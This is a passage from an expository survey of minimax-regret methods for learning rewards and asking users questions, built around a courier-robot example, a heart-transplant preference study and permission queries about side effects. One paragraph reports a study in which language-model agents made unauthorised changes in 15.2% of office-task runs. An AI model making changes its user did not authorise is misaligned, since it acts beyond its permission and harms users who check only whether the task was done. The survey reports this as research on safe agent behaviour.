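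The designer can also stop early. The master problem gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, since its adversary has fewer options, and the subproblem gives the current policy's maximum regret. On random test problems, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between these two values narrowed quickly at first.

The subproblem takes up most of the computing time. It is non-convex because r and g must be chosen together and are multiplied by each other. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, in which a binary variable for each state and action records whether the adversary's policy takes that action. The computation grows quickly with the number of states, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. Maximin avoids this difficulty because it can treat each time step separately. Doing the same with regret would let the adversary change the reward function from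 step to step, as if the user valued a flower bed at 0 minutes on the first trip and 40 on the second.

As a shortcut, Regan and Boutilier let the 0-or-1 variables take values in between. Their estimates of minimax regret were off by well under 10% on average, and each calculation took less than 3 seconds for the problem with two servers and 90 states. But the shortcut can miss the adversary's strongest reply, so it may underestimate regret. A system that stops asking when this estimate is small would still need one exact calculation of the final policy's maximum regret, or some other upper limit on it, to have the guarantee.

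Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, restrict the adversary to policies that are best for at least one reward function in R. These policies divide R into regions, as the courier's three routes divide the range of w at 5 and 30. Their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has found them all, and its running time is proportional to the number of policies it finds. This made it orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method they compared it with, but the number of policies can be very large. They also cite a proof that computing minimax regret is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

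*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains hard even with a finite list of possible environments, if the policy may not randomise. It gives an exact search method that rules out large groups of policies at once. It also considers preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them once the true environment is known. In the experiments, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. If the courier had approval for both going across and taking the edge, and learned w just before leaving, its maximum regret would be 2 instead of 4.

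### Dependence on the menu

Adding an option can change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the courier could take another route that loses 10 minutes but restores half a flower bed on average, for a value of −10 + 0.5w. If w is 40, this route is worth 10 and the edge is worth −2, so the edge's maximum regret rises from 4 to 12. The maximum regret is still 10 for the long way round, and it is 20 for the new route and now 40 for going across. If the robot must pick a single route, it therefore switches from the edge to the long way round.

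Randomising removes this particular problem but not the general one. If the robot can mix routes, it does use the new route, taking it 2 times in 7 and the edge 5 times in 7, for a maximum regret of about 8.6. But suppose the new route loses 20 minutes and restores 0.6 of a bed. The best mixture is then the edge 3 times in 4 and the long way round 1 time in 4. The robot never takes the new route, but it stops going across and starts sometimes taking the long way round.

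Someone who controls the menu can exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly best in at least one scenario, a suitably designed addition to the menu can make it the minimax regret choice. They worry about firms that submit projects to a public planner. Another consequence is that pairwise choices can go in a circle. Suppose the user could be any of three people, who value route A at 2, 1 and 0, route B at 0, 2 and 1, and route C at 1, 0 and 2. When only two routes are on offer, minimax regret selects A over B, B over C and C over A.

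Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, a continuous rule based on regrets can avoid menu dependence only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, so a different function of the regrets would not help. Comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one makes the rule harder to manipulate, but the rule then no longer limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best.

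Defenders of minimax regret reply that only certain additions can change the choice. Anderson and Zachary describe a set of eight axioms, due to the economist Jörg Stoye, that only minimax regret satisfies. One of them says that if some existing option is at least as good as a new one in every scenario, adding the new one makes no difference unless it is chosen. The restoring route that loses 10 minutes can still change the choice under this axiom, because it is the best route for any user whose w is above about 23. Adding it gives those users a better route, so they really do lose more when the robot goes along the edge. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye treats menu dependence as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity, not simply as a mistake.

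This reply is fairly convincing for a robot, because its menu is everything it can do in its environment and no outside party is adding options. But designers decide which actions to include in the model, so giving a robot a new skill could change what it does even when it doesn't use the skill. The guarantee still holds after each change, although the user may find the robot's behaviour hard to understand.

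### The case for using probabilities

Bayesians object to worst-case rules in general. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility, with some probability assigned to each possible scenario. A rule that does not imply such probabilities must therefore violate at least one of the axioms. The argument depends on accepting those axioms, and defenders of minimax regret reject conditions such as menu independence.

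A more practical objection is that minimax regret introduces probabilities of its own. Lim and Park explain that at an equilibrium between the chooser and the adversary, the chooser's policy is also optimal under a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. For the courier, this prior gives w = 40 a probability of 1/8 and w = 0 a probability of 7/8. Going across and along the edge then both have an expected value of 5, which is why the robot can mix them. The 1/8 does not come from studying users, and it changes with the available routes. If the designer adds the route that loses 20 minutes and restores 0.6 of a bed, the probability of w = 40 rises to 3/4, although the designer has learned nothing new about the user.

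Lim and Park mainly study researchers who commit to a rule before seeing their data. They show that a minimax rule can then recommend an action that the researcher would reasonably reject after seeing the results. Elicitation can avoid this commitment by recalculating after each answer. A correct answer only removes reward functions from R, so minimax regret cannot rise.

The choice also depends heavily on the limits of R. If the designer had allowed w to be as high as 100, the maximum regret of the edge would be 14 and that of the long way round would still be 10, so the robot would take the long way round even if hardly anyone values a flower bed at more than 40 minutes. Anderson and Zachary prove that when the decision consists of n continuous quantities and the costs satisfy certain convexity conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. Planners who use minimax regret to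 avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. Wider limits are safer because R is more likely to contain the true reward, but they also give more influence to rewards that perhaps no user has.

The Bayesian approach is instead sensitive to the probability assigned to each value of w. If the chance that w = 40 is 10%, going across has the higher expected value, but above 12.5% the edge route does. A company with thousands of similar users could estimate this probability, but the designer of a robot for one new user would have to guess.

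A designer who knows something about the probabilities can use a rule between the two. Lim and Park discuss one such rule, which minimises the largest expected regret over a set of plausible priors. Suppose the designer is sure that w is either 0 or 40, and that the chance of 40 is between 5% and 10%. The largest expected regret is 3 for going across and 3.9 for the edge, so the robot goes across. If the chance could be as high as 20%, the largest expected regret for going across rises to 6, and the edge is better. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) refines this rule by giving the priors different weights. Such rules use evidence about users, but they limit only the average loss and do not protect each individual.

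The guarantee is a good reason to use minimax regret for elicitation, because it gives a clear test for when to stop asking questions. The objection about limits matters less if the system can ask about them. A user who says that a flower bed is worth less than 40 minutes rules out the range between 40 and 100, so nobody has to guess how likely those values were.

### Deciding whether the feedback is sufficient

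Regan and Boutilier's feasible set can also reflect what a system learns by watching someone act. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this into a general framework that treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. If more than one reward function satisfies all the constraints, the reward is only partially identifiable.

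Different kinds of feedback constrain the reward function differently. An expert demonstration implies that the expert's policy is the best one, or within some stated distance of the best. A comparison implies that one trajectory has at least as much total reward as another. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the designer knows how often the user prefers each trajectory, the constraint is much tighter. In the earlier example, the 88% preference for the long way round would fix w at about 12, whereas knowing only that the user prefers that route shows that w is at least 10.

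Lazzati and Metelli describe what the reward is for as a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. For planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. For predicting how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, x is a number and the loss is the error in that number. They recommend choosing the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call the loss that remains in the worst case the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that purpose:

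I = min over x of the max over r in R of L(r, x).

For planning, this is minimax regret.

Most reward learning methods pick one reward function from the feasible set more or less arbitrarily and optimise it, without indicating how large the loss could be.

Whether feedback is sufficient depends on its purpose and on the environment. Suppose the designer knows that w is between 12 and 25. The uninformativeness is 0 for choosing a route, because the edge is best throughout that range, but 6.5 for estimating w, because the best guess is the midpoint, which could be wrong by that much. If the same robot moves to a garden where a trip along the edge destroys 0.3 beds on average instead of 0.2, the edge is best only up to w = 20, and choosing it could lose up to 1.5 minutes.

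In an earlier approach, the designer checked only whether all the remaining reward functions were equivalent for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli object that this treats small and large differences alike. If w is between 0 and 6, the designer cannot be certain which route is best, but going across loses at most 0.8 minutes. If that loss is acceptable, the designer needs no more feedback.

A simulated road illustrates the method. A person called Alice assigns unknown rewards to three kinds of object on the road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in value could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The best estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas a reward function chosen arbitrarily from the feasible set could give an error of 1.64.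 The estimate was quite close to the true difference of 0.39. But because the range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback was not enough to establish which policy Alice preferred.

This is a small demonstration with simulated feedback, and the algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli analyse handles only this kind of comparison. The algorithm is efficient because each end of the range can be found by solving a convex problem. Planning still requires the search for the adversary's best reply that made Regan and Boutilier's method computationally demanding. However, the framework gives a common test for any kind of feedback. If the uninformativeness exceeds what the user can accept, the system needs more feedback. If no more is available, the user has to accept a weaker guarantee.

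## Choosing the questions that reduce regret

Before the user has answered anything, the courier's best single route is along the edge, which could lose the user up to 4 minutes. If that is too much, the robot has to ask a question. If it has to pick one route and cannot mix them at random, asking whether a flower bed is worth at least 5 minutes works better than asking about 20 minutes, which would halve the range of w. A user who says no to 20 minutes might not care about flowers at all, so the edge could still lose 4 minutes.

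| Questions and answers | Remaining range of w | Route | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 40 | Edge | 4 |
| At least 20? No | 0 to 20 | Edge | 4 |
| At least 20? Yes | 20 to 40 | Edge or long way round | 2 |
| At least 5? No | 0 to 5 | Across | 0 |
| At least 5? Yes | 5 to 40 | Edge | 2 |
| At least 5? Yes. At least 30? No | 5 to 30 | Edge | 0 |
| At least 5? Yes. At least 30? Yes | 30 to 40 | Long way round | 0 |

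If the user says yes to 5 and no to 30, w could still be anywhere from 5 to 30, which is more than 60% of the original range. Knowing w more precisely would not change the route.

Starting with 20 does no harm if the user will answer two questions. The robot can ask about 5 after a no and about 30 after a yes, and regret again falls to zero. Starting with 5 is better if the user might stop after one question.

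Finding good questions is easy with one unknown weight and three routes. The claim that a few questions are enough is harder to defend when the reward function contains dozens or hundreds of unknown numbers.

### Bound queries

The courier's questions are bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) ≥ b?", where b lies between the current lower and upper limits on that reward. A yes raises the lower limit to b, and a no lowers the upper limit to b. If the user is unsure, the system can assume the reward is within some small distance of b.

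A yes-or-no answer is easier to give than an exact figure, but the user still has to judge a reward against a number. Regan and Boutilier point out that a standard gamble, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery, avoids this. For the courier, the system could ask, "Would you rather lose one flower bed for certain, or toss a coin and lose 40 minutes if it lands heads?" The coin toss loses 20 minutes on average, so a user who prefers it values a bed at 20 minutes or more. To ask about 5 minutes instead, the system would offer a one-in-eight chance of losing 40.

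This translation assumes that the user cares only about the average number of minutes lost. Someone with an appointment might be able to spare 20 minutes but not 40, and so refuse the coin toss even though a bed is worth 25 minutes to them. The system would then wrongly conclude that w is below 20.

Comparisons between policies can set the same limits. To find out whether w is at least 5, the system could compare going across with taking the edge by asking, "Over five trips, would you give up 20 minutes to save four flower beds?" Regan and Boutilier suggest that questions like this, which compare counts of the events that matter to the reward, are promising. They expect people to find whole policies harder to compare, and step-by-step trajectories may contain irrelevant detail.

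### Two rules for choosing the next question

To choose the best next bound query, a system could work out the minimax regret after each possible answer to each possible question. That would take too long in a large problem, so Regan and Boutilier use two simple rules. Both depend on the gap between the highest and lowest values that a reward could still have:

Δ(s, a) = max r(s, a) − min r(s, a), over all r in R.

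Under the rule called halve the largest gap, the system asks about the state and action with the largest Δ(s, a). Under the current-solution rule, it asks about the pair with the largest value of

max { f(s, a) · Δ(s, a), g(s, a) · Δ(s, a) },

where f gives the visitation frequencies of the minimax regret policy and g gives those of the adversary's policy. Under both rules, b is the midpoint of the remaining range, so either answer halves the gap.

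The frequencies matter because learning the reward for an action that neither policy takes cannot reduce the regret of f against g. Suppose the courier's reward also includes an unknown penalty, between 0 and 100 minutes, for driving through a pond that none of the three routes goes near. Under the largest-gap rule, the robot asks about the pond twice before it asks about flower beds. Under the current-solution rule, the pond scores 0 and flower beds score 40, because the minimax regret policy takes the edge and the adversary replies by going across, which destroys one bed on average.

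The current-solution rule can also waste questions. If every delivery is a nuisance to the user, by an unknown amount between 0 and 50 minutes, the nuisance scores 50 and the robot asks about it first. But the nuisance lowers the value of every route equally, so the answer cannot affect which route the robot chooses. Weighting each gap by the difference between the two frequencies would avoid this particular mistake.

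Neither rule searches for the best threshold. When w is the only unknown, both start with 20. Repeated halving happens to reach 5 and 30 in this example, but it can take three questions when two would be enough.

### Experiments with simulated users

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. They tried each rule with two ways of choosing a policy, minimax regret and maximin. A simulated user answered every question correctly from the true rewards.

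Minimax regret combined with the current-solution rule worked best. It reduced maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, so the later ones served mainly to prove that it was good.

Regan and Boutilier measured the remaining uncertainty by adding up the gaps for all 50 rewards. At the end, 67.8% of the original total remained under the current-solution rule, compared with 15.6% under the largest-gap rule. The largest-gap rule produced much more information about the user, but regret fell more slowly. Under the current-solution rule, the system asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones.

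Minimax regret with the current-solution rule led to policies with better worst-case values than the maximin procedures did, except very early on, even though maximin is designed to raise the worst-case value. The minimax-regret procedure did better because its questions were more useful.

In the problem with two servers and 900 pairs of state and action, true regret and estimated minimax regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The questions covered an average of 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of the total, compared with 68% when the system used maximin with the same questioning rule. Some of the saving came from the structure of the problem. For example, the reward is the sum of the two servers' separate utilities, and neither utility falls when demand or resources increase.

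These results support the claim that a system can find a good policy while leaving most of the reward unknown. They are weaker evidence that a person could reasonably answer all the questions required. In the second problem, the answers would come from servers running computationally intensive simulations, so human patience would not be a limit. A hundred questions is a lot to ask someone about a task with only 10 states. But the random problems treated all 50 rewards as unrelated, whereas many real reward functions depend on a handful of weights and may therefore need fewer questions.

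### Keeping the wait short

Each answer changes the feasible set, so the system may have to recalculate minimax regret while the user waits for the next question. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, do most of the computation in advance. Like Oh and Kim, they first list the policies that are best for at least one reward function in R. The system can then find the adversary's strongest reply by solving one small linear program for each policy on the list.

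A partial list of policies is often enough to estimate minimax regret. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, a list of 500 policies gave an estimate within 2% of the exact figure, and each calculation took less than 0.4 seconds on average. Building the list took almost two hours, but a designer can do this once, before any user answers questions.

The number of reward parameters limits this method more than the number of states does. In problems with 64 states, the complete list contained on average about 10 policies with four reward parameters and over 6,000 with eight. The average time to build it rose from 5 seconds to 22 hours.

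A partial list of policies can underestimate regret, as can the shortcut in Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper, so the system might stop asking too early. Their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, gives an algorithm that limits this error. If, for every reward function in R, some policy on the list comes within ε of the best possible value, then the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most ε above the estimate. The system can therefore safely stop when the estimate plus ε is acceptable. In their tests, ε fell to less than 1% of its initial value after 500 policies.

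They also revise the list between questions. Once the courier's user has said that a bed is worth at least 5 minutes, going across is never better than taking the edge, so the system can drop going across from the list. In larger problems, dropping such policies lets the system add others that reduce ε, without slowing down the calculation.

### Questions chosen for information

Other systems choose the question whose answer should tell them the most about the true reward. They start with a probability for each possible reward function and calculate the expected information gain:

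H(answer) − average over r of H(answer if r is the true reward).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from the user's inconsistency, so the system does not favour questions that people answer more or less at random.

For the courier, suppose every w between 0 and 40 is equally likely and the user makes no mistakes. Asking about 20 minutes gains 1 bit, because the two answers are equally likely. Asking about 5 minutes gains only 0.54 bits, because seven users in eight would say yes. A system that maximises information gain would therefore ask about 20 minutes.

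Asking about 5 is better for reducing regret, however. Before any question, the edge has the lowest expected regret, at 0.5 minutes. Whichever answer the user gives about 20, no other route does better than the edge, so that answer alone doesn't reduce expected regret. Asking about 5 cuts it to 0.25 minutes. The extra information from asking about 20 may still be useful later, if the user answers more questions or the robot moves to another garden.

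In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) choose questions for the information they provide, to help designers who overlook something. They build on the idea from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a written reward is evidence about what works in the designer's training environment. In their example, Alice adjusts the reward for a flight-booking assistant until the assistant picks the flight she wants, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. She also dislikes overnight flights, but she forgot to penalise them because the assistant never chose one, and it later buys her one.

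Alice's final reward function shows only which flight she considers best in the training environment. To learn more, the system asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but by choosing the second she reveals that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this method with simulated designers on booking flights and navigating a small grid. Each designer answered 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured regret in 100 new ones. Even with random questions, asking designers to pick from small sets of reward functions led to lower regret after as few as five questions than repeatedly asking them to pick from the full set. Selecting informative questions lowered regret further, especially later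 on, when random questions rarely addressed the remaining uncertainty. Larger sets were more informative at the start, because the answers quickly showed which behaviour was best in training.

The designers' answers were sometimes wrong, but the system was given their error rate, which it would have to estimate for real people. The results are averages over new environments, so they don't limit the worst loss. The method also cannot learn about a feature missing from the training environment. In a park without flower beds, the courier behaves the same way for every value of w, so comparing behaviour there reveals nothing about w.

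*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by asking designers about new environments. The system proposes the environment where it expects to learn most from the designer's next reward function, and the designer then writes one that works there. For the courier, it could propose a garden if its simulated environments included one.

He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car merging into another lane. With simulated designers, it produced lower regret than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. The most useful environments often looked easy. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

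The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They counted violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, in environments the experts had not seen. The rewards designed with the system's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged some proposed situations, such as narrowly avoiding another vehicle, to be failures even though these violated none of the criteria. This small study used a simplified task, but it is evidence that people can give useful answers about environments they would not have thought of themselves.

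### Heart transplants and preferences about outcomes

People asked what a system should do may confuse what they want with how to achieve it. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, make this objection to the usual way of eliciting preferences about organ allocation. In earlier studies, participants chose which of two patients should have priority, or said whether blood type matters more than distance. Someone might favour nearby patients only because they believe that short journeys save lives. An optimiser can calculate whether short journeys do save lives, but the person has to supply how much they value lives saved.

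Zilberstein and colleagues therefore ask people to compare the overall results of two allocation systems. Each result lists six measures: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the overall transplant rate, the transplant rates for socio-economically and biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance that hearts travel. In one example, the second option has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants, and the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities is 5.5 percentage points lower. Participants can prefer either option or say the choice is too close to call.

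The researchers assume that a person's utility is linear:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where each x is one of the six results, rescaled so that higher is better, and the weights are non-negative. If someone prefers x to y, then w · (x − y) must be at least 0. Each answer cuts away the weights that would have implied the opposite preference.

The algorithm has two phases. The first uses up to 30 questions chosen to shrink the set of possible weights quickly. For each question, it finds a central point of the set and constructs two results that would tie under the weights at that point. The two results differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain, so either answer tends to remove a large part of the set. This works well in practice, but it can stall, and there is no known limit in advance on how many questions it needs.

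If the weights w are still too uncertain, the algorithm switches to sieving. It creates a fine grid of candidate results, each a vector of length 1. The candidate a person likes best points in almost the same direction as w, so the algorithm can estimate the weights by finding that candidate. In each round, it uses the person's answers to rank a random sample of candidates. If they prefer A to B and B to C, then w · (A − B) and w · (B − C) are both at least 0. By combining such inequalities, the algorithm can eliminate many other candidates without asking about them. On average, each round eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates.

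With d measures and a permitted error of ε in the weights, the expected number of questions in the sieving phase grows no faster than

d² · log²(1/ε) · log(d · log(1/ε)).

In the worst case, any method needs at least a constant multiple of d · log(1/ε) questions to guarantee similar accuracy. In simulations with six measures, the combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either phase alone, and fewer than an earlier minimax regret method that the researchers adapted to the same goal. The combined algorithm needed about as many questions as the most efficient existing method, but had 30% less error when the answers were noisy. Because these tests required every method to learn the weights accurately, they do not show that minimax regret needs more questions to choose a good policy.

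The researchers then tested the algorithm on 26 people from academic communities. It asked between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. These figures exclude people who gave up, typically after about 8 questions, so a survey that needs 40 answers may lose many respondents.

Each participant answered 10 further questions as a check. The learned utility functions predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% when the researchers left out those that were too close to call. Most mistakes occurred when the two options had similar predicted utilities. When the researchers excused errors of up to 0.1 in utility, the figures rose to 91.2% and 93.6%.

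The researchers also tried language models, which could use participants' written explanations and did not have to assume linear utility. Among the 13 participants who gave explanations, the linear model predicted 82.3% of the answers and the best language model method predicted 79.2%. The difference is only about four answers out of 130, so it does not establish that the linear model is better, but the simpler model did no worse on these answers.

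The researchers averaged the participants' weights to choose a policy. Life years gained had the largest weight (0.37), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28). They trained an allocation policy on US data from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. A policy's competitive ratio is its utility divided by that of the best allocation with perfect knowledge of future patients and donors.

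| Policy | Life years gained per donor | Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | Average miles per donor | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.66 |
| Most predicted life years gained | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.92 |
| Optimised for elicited utility | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.95 |
| Best with hindsight | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy comes close to the best possible result, but most of its improvement over current policy did not require elicitation. Giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieves a ratio of 0.92. Elicitation added 0.03, mainly by raising transplant rates for disadvantaged patients, and also showed that the life-years rule was already close to what participants wanted.

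The ratio cannot reveal mistakes in the elicited weights, because the researchers used the same weights to train and score the policy. The participants also disagreed considerably. Their weights on waiting-list survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A policy that maximises average utility may leave some participants with large regret.

### Why a few questions need a simple reward

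The linear formula keeps the number of questions manageable. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utilities can take any monotone form, finding a result that maximises the total utility of just two people can require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with d. A utility is monotone if improving one measure without worsening another never makes a person worse off.

The proof uses results that do equally well on half of the measures and score zero on the rest. A person might accept any collection of these results, so a questioner who learns that they accept one can't infer whether they accept the others. There are 20 such results with 6 measures, but 184,756 with 20 measures. In the worst case, a questioner may have to learn about a large share of them to find one that both people accept.

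This bound applies to exact answers for worst-case utilities, so an approximate answer for an ordinary person may take far fewer questions. But the bound does make the claim that a few questions are enough depend on an assumption about people's preferences. The courier's reward, for example, gives every flower bed the same value. If the user would tolerate losing one bed but not the last one, no single value of w is correct, and the questions about 5 and 30 minutes could lead to the wrong route.

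### When the available policies change

Zilberstein and colleagues want to reuse what they learn about people's values, so they choose questions to try to learn the weights instead of using minimax regret. Regret that is small for one set of policies may not be small for another, and the set of achievable results can change with the supply of donors, the patients on the waiting list and medical practice.

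The courier has this problem when it moves to the garden where a trip along the edge destroys 0.3 beds. Suppose the user has said that a bed is worth at least 5 minutes but less than 30, so the edge had a maximum regret of 0 in the original garden. In the new garden, the edge still has the smallest maximum regret, but it is now 3 minutes, because at w = 30 the edge is worth −3 and the long way round is worth 0.

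If the robot had instead learned that w was between 10 and 12.5, it would know that the edge was best in both gardens. Narrowing w that far takes four questions if each one halves the range, while choosing a route in the original garden takes at most two. The difference is small for one weight, but asking four questions about each of 50 unrelated rewards would take 200 questions, whereas the regret method needed fewer than 100. For the 900 rewards in the server problem, it would take 3,600 questions instead of about 200.

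Zilberstein and colleagues also show that the two aims coincide if regret covers every conceivable result. Let u be the true weights and û the estimate, both scaled to length 1. Among all results of length 1, the best has a value of 1, and the one chosen using û has a value of û · u. The regret is therefore

1 − û · u = ½ · ‖û − u‖².

Reducing the maximum regret to ε²/2 is then the same as ensuring that the weights are wrong by at most ε. Choosing between the methods means choosing which possible policies the guarantee should cover.

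A designer who can anticipate some changes can choose a set of questions in between. To cover both gardens, the robot can first ask whether a bed is worth at least 20 minutes, then ask about 5 minutes if the answer is no or 30 if it is yes. These two questions limit regret to half a minute in either garden. The question about 20 minutes is a poor choice if the robot can ask only one question in the original garden, but a good first question if the robot may move.

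If the user is still available after the move, the robot doesn't need to anticipate it. The user's earlier answers are still true, so the feasible set remains valid. The robot can recalculate maximum regret in the new garden, find that it has risen to 3, and then ask about 20 minutes, which brings regret down to at most 0.5. Asking fewer questions at the start therefore seems worthwhile for a household robot whose user can answer one now and then, as long as the robot recognises that its environment has changed.

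The objection is much stronger for transplant policy. Officials cannot survey the public again whenever the waiting list changes, and six weights are few enough to learn in advance. But even precise weights transfer only to environments where the same things matter. For example, the exact value of a flower bed doesn't help a robot decide whether it may drive through a pond.

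## Asking about side effects the user did not mention

If a user hasn't told a robot whether it may enter a pond, the robot could stay out until the user gives permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) builds a method on this rule and uses minimax regret to decide which permissions to ask for. Singh (2017) presented the work earlier at the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop.

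The method addresses side effects, which are changes that aren't part of the goal. A robot that cleans a house may also move furniture, open doors and scare the cat. The user might not mind these effects, but might mind a great deal if an open door lets the cat escape. Users rarely have the time, patience or foresight to list everything that should stay as it is, and they may wrongly assume that the robot knows how cats behave.

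Software agents have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the goal, so a user who checks only whether the task is done would miss these changes.

### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues describe the world as a list of features, such as the robot's location, the position of each box and whether each door is open. A feature is free if the user doesn't mind the robot changing it, and locked if the robot must leave it alone. The robot knows that some features are free and others are locked. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user permits a change.

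The robot then looks for a safely optimal policy, which has the highest value among policies that change only features it knows to be free. As in Regan and Boutilier's method, it solves a linear program over visitation frequencies. An extra constraint sets the frequency to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every unmentioned attribute at its current level, but here the robot has a list of the attributes and can ask about them. Its questions are simpler than bound queries because the user only has to say whether a change is acceptable, not how bad it would be.

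### Which changes are worth asking about

In the main example, a user asks a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The house has a carpet, three boxes (b1, b2 and b3) and three doors (d1, d2 and d3), of which only d1 is open. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through d1 and d2, and the robot must either move a box or walk around all three. Suppose the routes take the times below, and that a long detour changes nothing in the house.

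| Route | Unknown features it changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past the first box | b1, d2 | 14 |
| Past the second box | b2, d2 | 16 |
| Around the boxes | d2 | 20 |
| Detour | None | 30 |

Each of these is a dominating policy, meaning it would be safely optimal for some combination of permissions. An unknown feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it, so the carpet, b1, b2 and d2 are relevant. The robot never needs to ask about b3 or d3, because no combination of permissions would make it worth moving that box or opening that door.

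With seven unknown features, there are 128 combinations of permissions to consider. The algorithm for finding the dominating policies avoids most of them:

1. It assumes that the user permits everything. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet. The best route now goes past the first box, so b1 and d2 are relevant.
3. It locks the carpet and b1. The best route goes past the second box, so b2 is relevant.
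4. It locks the carpet and d2, which leaves only the detour.
5. It locks the carpet, b1 and b2, and finds the route around the boxes.

The four relevant features have 16 subsets, but the algorithm can skip 11 of them. For example, locking b1 alone cannot change the best route, because the route over the carpet doesn't involve b1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every dominating policy. In the worst case, the number of calculations doubles with each additional relevant feature, but irrelevant features don't increase it.

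### Comparing one question with another

Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot already knows a safe route, such as the detour, and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. It can ask about k features, and the user says whether each is free or locked.

Let q be the set of features in the question and c the set of features that the user would permit the robot to change. Then u(q, c) is the value of the best safe policy after the user answers. The maximum regret of the question is

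MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)],

where q′ can be any question about k relevant features. The minimax-regret query is the question for which this number is smallest.

Regret here compares questions, whereas Regan and Boutilier use it to compare policies. The adversary chooses what the user would permit and which other question the robot should have asked. If k is 2 and value is measured in seconds saved, some of the possible questions compare as follows.

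| Question | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and d2 | User permits only b1 and d2 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Carpet and b1 | User permits only b1 and d2 | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| b1 and d2 | User permits only the carpet | 30 | 10 | 20 |

None of the other pairs does better than 16, so the robot should ask about the carpet and d2.

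A small maximum regret means only that no other question of the same size could have helped much more. The robot may still end up with a bad route. For example, if every faster route needed two permissions and the robot could ask about only one feature, every question would have a maximum regret of zero because none could help, and the robot would still take the 30-second detour. The robot can therefore use this measure to decide what to ask, but it needs something else, such as the regret of a policy, to decide when to stop asking.

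Checking every possible question becomes slow as k grows. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts with one question, finds the adversary's strongest reply, and adds the features that the reply changes to a pool. It then tries other questions made from features in the pool, and stops when the replies add no new features. Suppose there are many routes of different speeds, each crossing a different carpet. If k is 2, the pool stops growing once it contains the carpets on the three fastest routes, and the best question asks about the carpets on the two fastest. If instead one route crosses all the carpets and avoiding each one adds the same delay, the algorithm has to evaluate every pair.

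A greedy method is quicker. It repeatedly finds the route that would cause the current question the most regret, and adds that route's features to the question. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues show a case where the greedy question has a maximum regret of 10 and the best question has a maximum regret of 1. These costs would produce that result:

- The best route crosses carpets A and B and costs nothing.
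- Going around B costs 1.
- A separate route over carpet C costs 10.
- The safe route costs 20.

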